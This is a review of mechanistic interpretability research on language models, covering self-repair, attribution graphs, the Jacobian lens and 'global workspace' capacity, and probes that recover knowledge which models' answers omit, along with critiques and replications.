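A model can learn to combine tasks without training on prompts that mix them. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model on one task at a time, and it still divided its probability about equally between two tasks when the prompt contained equal numbers of examples of each. When Llama-3 8B received a mixed prompt, the activation that encodes the task fell between the activations for the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two task activations also made both answers likely, but it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than a mixed prompt did, so averaging explains only part of how the model combines tasks.

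With six operations on the same number, such as doubling and squaring it, larger Qwen-1.5 models generally placed more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs. But when a prompt mixed tasks that asked for the first or last letter of a word, every model tested gave the last letter a probability near zero.

The tasks also remain alternatives, because each supplies a complete answer. When a model adds two numbers, by contrast, two pathways each supply part of one answer. Xiong and colleagues found that after the first token the model tends to continue with a single task, so sampling that token discards most of the other tasks.

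### Components that compensate for a missing one

Some components contribute more when another component is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the head's original contribution to the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when the head was removed. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3.

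Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so removing a component raised the correct token's score.

Self-repair may look like evidence of unused ability, but some of it comes from simple rescaling. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. If r is the old size divided by the new one, and the replacement output contributes nothing, the correct token's score changes by

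(r − 1) × original score − r × the head's contribution

With an original score of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and r = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling has made up more than half of the 0.5 loss without any component supplying new information. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components add. When a head is missing, these neurons have less to cancel, so more of the remaining support reaches the output. An ordinary pass therefore does not use the full contribution of every component. Using it would not necessarily improve the answer, since the compensation mostly restores a prediction the model was already making. Self-repair is also another reason removal tests can mislead.

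### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. These cases are good evidence that parallel pathways exist in Haiku, but not good evidence of how often each kind of combination occurs.

The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. In the 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22%. Error terms make the graph's output match the original exactly, but they are unexplained. On one request with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the prompt were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

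Fixing the attention patterns hides another part of the computation. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku copied the letter "B" from the prompt, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step affected the attention patterns. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so researchers can miss a pathway that another one has completely suppressed.

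Researchers have since applied the method to more models. Anthropic released its tools for open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of its software on models with up to 14 billion weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the graphs to a 4-billion-weight model that also reads images, although human experts still have to work out the final circuit.

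*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examines models that answer from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs, while answers unfaithful to the evidence had fragmented ones. This fits the idea that models make some errors because they fail to combine relevant information. But this is only a correlation, and easier questions might produce both better answers and better-connected graphs.

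The number of features also makes a complete check impractical. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even short conversations can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or exact wording. The average of 235 active features per token does not show how many ideas Haiku can use together, because several features often represent one idea and the count partly reflects the training set-up, as it does with sparse autoencoders. Estimating the number of ideas requires a different tool, such as the Jacobian lens.

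## The small set of concepts a model can hold ready for reasoning

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the most direct measurement so far of how many ideas a language model can reason with at once. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either next or later on. Only a small part of each activation matches such words, but the model relies on that part when it has to reason without writing anything down. The researchers compare this part to the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience, in which the brain makes a few selected pieces of information available to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

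Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers repeated key ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6.

### How the Jacobian lens works

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers can look for such hidden steps with an older tool, the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last. It works well near the last layer but poorly in earlier ones, because the direction that represents a concept can change from layer to layer.

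The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. A Jacobian is a table that gives how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. Here the inputs are the numbers in the activation h at layer l and position t, and the outputs are the numbers in the final vector at that position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

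J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ at or after t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J(l) and then apply the model's own last steps, where W is the output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h))

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. On the legs prompt, "spider" shows up in the middle layers.

The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, called its lens vector, which is the token's row in the product of W and J(l). Moving an activation along the "spider" vector makes the model more likely to say "spider", on average across many contexts. A direction may promote a word in one context and suppress it in another, but averaging cancels such effects and leaves a general readiness to say the word.

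Gurnee and colleagues compared their method, the Jacobian lens, with the logit lens and with the tuned lens, which uses a separately trained map to predict the model's output from each layer. On six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, the Jacobian lens found the steps most reliably. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead.

Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, they show ideas that often persist from one token to the next. The workspace is the content of this middle band. In the last few layers, the readouts switch to the next word. A model can work in stages across the layers of the middle band. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the readout was 21, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end.

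### How much the workspace holds

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so lens vectors can add up to the same activation in many different ways. The researchers therefore look for an approximation that uses only k of them, none with a negative weight:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Adding even a random vector improves the fit a little, so the count stops when another lens vector would help less than a random one. By this measure, the median number of active vectors was about 25 in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the model.

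These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after a correction for what random directions would explain. The rest of the activation contains many other active features, so the count of 25 covers only some of the features that are active.

The figure of 25 is also not a count of separate ideas, because one word can bring several related words into the readout. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", its readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens in any middle layer.

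| What the lens counted | Typical number |
|---|---|
| Active lens vectors at one position and layer | about 25 |
| Unrelated list words, across all the middle layers | about 6 |
| Unrelated list words, in one middle layer | 1 to 2 |
| List words from one category, across all the middle layers | nearly all 80 |

When the words were unrelated, about six were present at a time however long the list became, and older words dropped out. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present within the first few items, including ones the model had not read yet. (More than 25 words can count as present because each layer has its own top 25.) The model was evidently representing the category through many of its members, not storing 80 separate items. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

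The figures for unrelated words better indicate how many independent ideas the workspace holds. They may still underestimate the maximum, because the model only had to read the lists. A task that required ten unrelated words at once might load more of them. A word that leaves the workspace is still in the prompt, where attention can retrieve it.

How many things a model can hold at once depends on what it is doing with them. In another experiment, the model copied a fixed sentence while concentrating on two things. When both were simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, 46% of the tokens with one in the top ten also had the other, close to the 53% expected if neither affected the other. For a concept and an arithmetic problem, the overlap was only 9%, against an expected 29%. The two mostly appeared at different tokens, and the answer to the problem reached the top five on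 72% of trials instead of 95%.

Competing interpretations of one word also seem to exclude each other. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a blend of two countries' starting vectors. The activation reflected the proportions of the blend in early layers, but from about the layer where the workspace begins, it was usually close to one country or the other, even when the blend was balanced. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active together in Haiku, but those were two options for a word the model had not yet written.

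### Whether the model uses these concepts

A word in the readout might play no part in the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the activation. If c₁ is the strength of the "spider" vector v₁ and c₂ the strength of the "ant" vector v₂, the exchange is

new h = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

The exchange leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. After it, Sonnet 4.5 answered the question about legs with "6" instead of "8". Across 50 questions with one hidden step, this kind of exchange produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

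Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". If the "ant" vector had worked only because it already contained some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

These results leave open whether parts of the activation outside the workspace carry the same concept equally well. To check, the researchers built representations of concepts without using the lens. In one test, they averaged the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a workspace part, which a few lens vectors could reproduce, and the remainder. The workspace part made up only 6–7% of the variance.

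In the naming test, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped this item for another using each part in turn, keeping every change the same size. They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, using representations averaged over prompts that implied the hidden concept in different ways.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming test: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
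|---|---|---|
| The lens vector alone | 88% | 60% |
| The workspace part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's workspace values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming test somewhat favours the workspace part, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. The two-step questions are stronger evidence, because the model never says the swapped concept. Swapping the rest of the representation still changed more than a quarter of the answers to these questions. But most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept the concept's workspace values fixed, so the rest of the representation seems to affect answers mainly by changing the workspace in later layers.

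The model can also use one vector to answer many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and in 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none about numbers. Exchanges tended to fail where the original concept was already weak in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them along directions that do not match the vectors for number words.

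The network's weights help explain how such a small part of the activation can have such large effects. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads also copied workspace content from one position to another. The researchers added a concept to the activations on the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when they disabled the 1% of middle-layer heads most specialised for this copying. Disabling random heads did not lower the rate.

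### Which tasks need the workspace

A model can still do much of its work when its workspace contains the wrong concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

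Line length gave a similar result. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked what letter the count began with, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote a number.

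To measure the overall dependence, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They spared the vectors of words the model was already likely to say next, so that the damage would fall on hidden reasoning. They then ran fourteen tasks:

- Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar were almost unaffected, even when the band was at its widest.
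- Multi-step questions, translation, summarising, analogies, open trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets suffered badly. Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 on these tasks, and its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero.

The tasks that need the workspace are not always the ones one would expect. Trivia questions and exam questions both test stored knowledge, but only the trivia questions required the model to produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the workspace.

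The limit of about six unrelated ideas seems to apply when the model has to report something or combine ideas in a way that the particular question requires, without writing down the steps. It does not restrict how many relevant features the model can use at once. For example, when writing a sentence in Spanish, the model can use its features for the language, grammar, tense, tone and line length together without naming any of them in the workspace.

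### Why writing out the steps helps

With the workspace vectors removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the text held intermediate results that the workspace would otherwise have had to hold.

Writing down intermediate results relieves the workspace partly by storing them in the text. Once the model has written "21", it can use attention to look the number up at any later point, so the workspace at each new position is free for the next step. Reading a number back from the text is also more like the extraction tasks the model could still do without the workspace.

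Writing out intermediate results also gives the model more sequential computation. Attention at each layer can read earlier positions, but only their activations from earlier layers, so the early layers at the next position cannot use a result that the model reached near the last layer. If the model writes the result as a token, the next pass can start from it. But a single token carries far less information than an activation, so the model has to recover any unwritten details from earlier activations or compute them again.

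In the study by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before answering helped models recover many encoded facts. It may have done so partly by easing the workspace's limits, but the study did not measure the workspace.

### Changing the contents with instructions

A prompt can load the workspace with a concept unrelated to the text the model is writing. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the readout partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the readout showed "nine" in one range of layers and "seven" in a later one. Neither the fruit nor the arithmetic appeared in the copied sentence.

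Over many trials, the target almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared on a substantial share of trials when the prompt told the model to think about it, and generally more often in larger models. The exact wording mattered in ways a user might not expect:

| Wording of the prompt | Effect on the workspace |
|---|---|
| "Think about X" | loads X most strongly |
| X mentioned with no instruction | loads X almost as strongly |
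| "Do not think about X" | loads X about as strongly as a mention |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | loads X much more weakly, but not at zero |

The pattern holds for concepts and for arithmetic, but results were less consistent when Opus 4.5 was asked to count characters silently. Depending on how the prompt asked for this, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct.

A prompt can also change which concepts are in the set without naming them. The researchers showed the model the same passage after two different questions. When the model was asked for the next word, it correctly continued with an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model used the information in both cases, and the question affected only whether the information became available to report.

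Instructions had much less effect outside the workspace. In one test, the prompt contained JavaScript code and an instruction to imagine the code was Python. The word "Python" rose in the readout, but a probe on the rest of the activation showed no change of language. Across four properties, including verb tense and capitalisation, such instructions shifted the probe readings by no more than about one standard deviation, compared with three to six for text that had the property.

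Prompts can therefore control a model's internal states, but only imprecisely. A prompt can determine which ideas the model holds ready, but naming an idea to exclude it may activate it instead. Much of the activation also still depends on the text the model is reading. A poor answer to one prompt may reflect the ideas that wording activated rather than those the model could have used. These experiments do not show whether prompts could reproduce every state that steering can create.

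### How far to trust the count

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, suspect that 25 is too high because it is well above the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory, and because many of the active words describe different aspects of one object or scene. They suggest that the contents might be better understood as a single state of mind than as dozens of separate items.

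The count could also be too low. Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out that the lens has a vector for each token, while the model may use concepts that no token names. It might have a single concept for "sheepdog", or separate concepts for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Separate tokens with the same meaning, such as "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", would instead inflate the count.

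Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the original lens has a problem with longer words, showing "blackmail" only as "black", and they tested a partial remedy. For about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to each word, then derived a vector from the model's activations just before the word. These vectors could identify "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" also changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which the original lens could not do. But this version sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and the researchers did not remeasure capacity with it.

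A list of words also leaves out how the ideas relate. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether "eight" counts the legs or the spiders. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers. It is unclear whether the early layers have no workspace or whether the lens cannot read it there.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens's averaging favours coherent features, which are directions along which small changes grow through the layers and have consistent effects. This preference explains the earlier empirical results. It also suggests that the lens could miss a feature that strongly affects the output in each context but pushes it in different directions from one context to another. The researchers take no position on whether coherent features amount to a global workspace.

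Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace with a shared capacity, because separate mechanisms for arithmetic and for creative writing could each use directions that the lens detects. The wide influence of the lens vectors is weaker evidence for a single workspace than it looks, since the method selects directions that influence the output. The interference between a concept and an arithmetic problem suggests some shared limit, but nobody has yet found the mechanism that determines what enters the workspace.

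Replications on open models have had mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B with two other researchers. Instructions were moderately successful at changing the readout, and swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model is less capable.

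On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step, so that test did not show that Qwen used the hidden step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared space that the lens partly captures, but is less certain about the details of that space.

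Anthropic released its code, and other developers have begun to apply the method more widely. *jspace lenses* provides fitted lenses for five open models, and *JLence* reimplements the experiments for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and weaker model, which may do too little hidden reasoning to be a fair test. Nanda's replication did not include the capacity experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues do not settle how the workspace changes with model size. The figures of 25 vectors and six unrelated words therefore describe Claude models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may differ.

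## Knowledge that probes find and answers leave out

The Jacobian lens detects only concepts tied to particular words, but a probe can look anywhere in the activation for any property that researchers can label, such as whether an answer is correct. If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does, the model may contain knowledge that its answers leave out. The strength of this evidence depends largely on what the researchers compare the probe with.

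### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge so that researchers can measure it in a model's outputs and in its activations on the same scale. A model knows a fact to the extent that it scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question, the researchers form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and compute

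K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A K of 1 means perfect knowledge of that question. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

K depends on how answers are scored. An external scoring function uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external one. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external functions: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted with the question and the answer. Their internal function was a linear probe on the model's activation after it reads both.

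One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B for four of the candidate answers:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
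| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| **K** | | **1/4** | **1/4** | **4/4** |

Two correct and two wrong answers make four pairs. The generation probability ranks one pair correctly, "Volvo" over "BMW Group". P(True) also ranks one correctly, "Volvo Buses" over "BMW", because a tie counts as a failure. The probe ranks all four correctly, although it gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct. K can therefore be perfect even when the probe assigns a low probability to a correct answer.

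### Answers that never come up

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these questions because each has a single answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, plus one by greedy decoding, and used a different model to compare each answer with the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among them, they added it.

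| Model | Test questions | How far internal K exceeded the best external K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,735 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,683 | about 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,770 | 14% |

The average gap is 40%, and the figure for Mistral follows from that average and the figures for the other two models. The gaps are relative, so if the best external K were 0.50, a 40% gap would mean an internal K of 0.70. The probe beat every external score on all four kinds of question in all three models.

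On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was still 7.2% when the researchers also required the model's probability for the reference answer to be below 1%. Sampling more answers is a poor way to retrieve stored facts like these.

### Error signals inside wrong answers

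Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier looked for signs of error in answers that models wrote freely. They trained probes on four Mistral and Llama models and ten datasets to predict whether an answer was right. The strength of the signal depended on the token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", it was strongest at "Hartford" and weaker at the end of the text.

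AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On trivia questions with the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, a probe at the answer itself reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the last token and 0.75 for the best score based on the output.

Orgad and colleagues then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked the right answer, Blaenavon. On trivia questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but was right at least once, greedy decoding scored 11%, a random choice 15% and the probe 53%. But where the model was usually right, the probe scored 89% and a majority vote 99%.

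The signal was also specific to the kind of task. A probe rarely did better than the output scores on a dataset it had not been trained on. Probes transferred somewhat between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. A model may therefore have separate signals for different skills and no general signal for truth.

### What a request requires

Probes can also find information about the task before the model writes anything. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied what a user's request would require of a model that can use tools. They labelled each request with three properties:

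- **Source:** does the answer need information from outside the request and the model's own knowledge?
- **Transformation:** does the information need further processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison?
- **World effect:** does the request change something, such as making a booking?

They trained a probe for each property on 1,600 requests, using the activation at the end of the prompt. They also explained the properties to the models, gave them four labelled examples and asked for the three labels in words. The table gives the share of 920 new requests for which all three labels were right.

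| Model | Probes | The model's stated labels | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.3% | 38.2 |

In Llama, most of the gap came from the source of the information, where the probe was right 97% of the time and the model's stated label was right 79% of the time. For world effect, their accuracy differed by about one percentage point. The probes alone were fully right on 29.6% of requests, and the stated labels alone on 3.6%.

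These gaps are large, but the probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while the prompts included only four. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the words of the requests alone, without any language model's activations. These classifiers scored 83–86%, well above the stated labels of all four models. Much of the gap may therefore come from learning the labelling rules from more examples. One rule, for instance, classes "find a hotel" as only looking something up, even if the user plans to book.

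### Whether the probe does the work itself

A probe might learn to work out a property from simpler information in the activation, or to rely on a shortcut in the data. A control can test for this by giving a classifier the same examples without the information that only the model's computation could supply.

Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One said that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asked how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the text-only classifiers' accuracy fell to 36–39%. The activations therefore contained information that those classifiers could not get from the wording, although the probes also relied partly on surface cues.

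Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran stricter controls on a logic task. Qwen3-0.6B read a set of premises and had to say whether a conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and half contained a single change that made them wrong. A probe tested on forms of argument absent from its training data reached an AUC of 0.96. Without the premises, it still reached 0.82, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. Where the wrong conclusion swapped two roles but kept the same words, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them, so in those cases it depended on how the conclusion related to the premises.

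Another experiment tested whether a model could follow an ant's moves on a grid, using wrong answers that no classifier could detect without the moves. The probe reached 0.70 on paths of two or three moves but only 0.58 on paths of four to six, despite 1,600 trials on the longer paths. A probe able to solve the task by itself should have done better on the longer paths, so it was more likely reading a result that the model had partly computed.

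Free-form answers are harder to interpret. When Qwen3-4B wrote its own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, while probes on the activations reached 0.82 to 0.84. The model's errors were often fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. This weakens studies that compare a probe only with output scores, as Orgad and colleagues did. However, length and completeness would hardly explain a choice between names such as "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon".

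In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the probe's training data, so the probe could not have memorised the answers for the rare facts. It could still have learned cues from the wording, such as the word "Volvo" in the bus example, which appears in the question and in both correct candidates. Such cues are less likely to explain why the probe also beat the external scores on questions about authors, because a book's title seldom contains a clue to who wrote it.

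A probe can also detect a different property from the one it is meant to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguished two kinds of factual error in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Some errors come from a strong association, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. In others, the answer depends little on the person named. The researchers separated the two kinds by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the output changed. For Llama, existing methods distinguished the second kind from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86–0.93, but the AUC was only 0.48–0.69 for errors based on associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true.

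Gekhman and colleagues partly guarded against this problem. They compared answers to the same question, so familiarity with the subject could not by itself favour the right one. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing the model's correct answer with a wrong one. Training on a mix of known and unknown questions might have taught the probe to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. A strong association with one wrong candidate could still mislead the probe.

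Differences in where the test cases come from can create a similar shortcut. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B detected urgent medical problems in 400 messages and case descriptions. A probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, while the model's replies caught 45% of the urgent ones. But doctors had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases for the study, and 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished doctor-written cases from real messages would have an AUC of about 0.83. The 45% was also too low, since the researchers counted 73% with a better method of reading the replies. Even with the corrected figure, the difference between the two numbers does not measure hidden knowledge, because the AUC measures how well the probe ranks urgent cases above harmless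 ones, while the detection rate depends on the model's threshold for calling a case urgent.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

A probe that scores a supplied answer has an easier task than a model that must produce one. P(True) is a good control for this because it also scores a supplied answer. It was the best external function in every test that Gekhman and colleagues ran, and in Llama it came much closer than the generation probabilities to matching the probe. A large part of the difference between what Llama stores and what it writes therefore arises because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The probe's remaining lead over P(True) needs another explanation.

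A preference for probable text is also unlikely to explain why the probe ranks some never-sampled answers highly. The probe could have learned such a preference, because the correct answers in its training data were the model's own first choices and the wrong ones came from sampling with extra randomness. But that preference would have pushed a never-sampled answer towards the bottom of the ranking.

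Recognizing the right answer has limited practical value if it isn't among the candidates. When the probe chose from the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when the researchers added the true answer wherever it was missing, but this further gain doesn't show that the model could have found those answers on its own.

### Whether the signal reaches the output

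Villuri and colleagues traced one failure to a bias toward YES. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its score for YES minus its score for NO was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. But the difference was always above zero, and on average it was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change.

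The information had therefore reached the output scores, where a general bias towards YES outweighed it. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other forms of argument raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by removing the bias. Reading activations added little beyond the output scores, and less in larger models:

| Model | AUC of output scores | AUC of probe |
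|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gaps in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how the candidates are ranked, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The tasks also differ in that the logic questions contain all the information needed to answer them, while rare facts have to come from the model's weights. The evidence for hidden knowledge in the strict sense is stronger for rare facts than for reasoning about a prompt.

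The choice of examples can also create a false gap. If researchers look only at a model's errors on yes-or-no questions, the right answer is always the opposite of what the model said, so a probe could recover it from the output alone. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, point out more generally that a probe's success on errors cannot show that the output lost information. They found that, on errors made late in training, classifiers trained on the final activation did no better than classifiers trained on the scores for the candidate answers.

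Probes can also find both the right answer and the wrong one that the model is about to give. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option and another to predict the model's choice. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy.

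In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested whether a model's intermediate activations, at the point where it selects an answer, favoured the first token of the true answer over the first tokens of similar answers, such as other birthplaces. Using three ways of reading the activations, they found this preference in a substantial share of failures. They also trained a control probe on random labels to guard against a probe that could fit any labels. When they raised the support for the true answer's first token to a level typical of correct answers, that token ranked first in most of the failures for most models. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a readable first token is weak evidence that the model could have completed the answer.

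Other signals seem to have little influence on the error they accompany. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted values in earlier steps of a problem. Replacing the corrupted value cut the probe's detections from 96–100% of cases to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) trained a probe to recognise medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. The probe did better than chance, but its score for a case did not correlate with whether steering helped.

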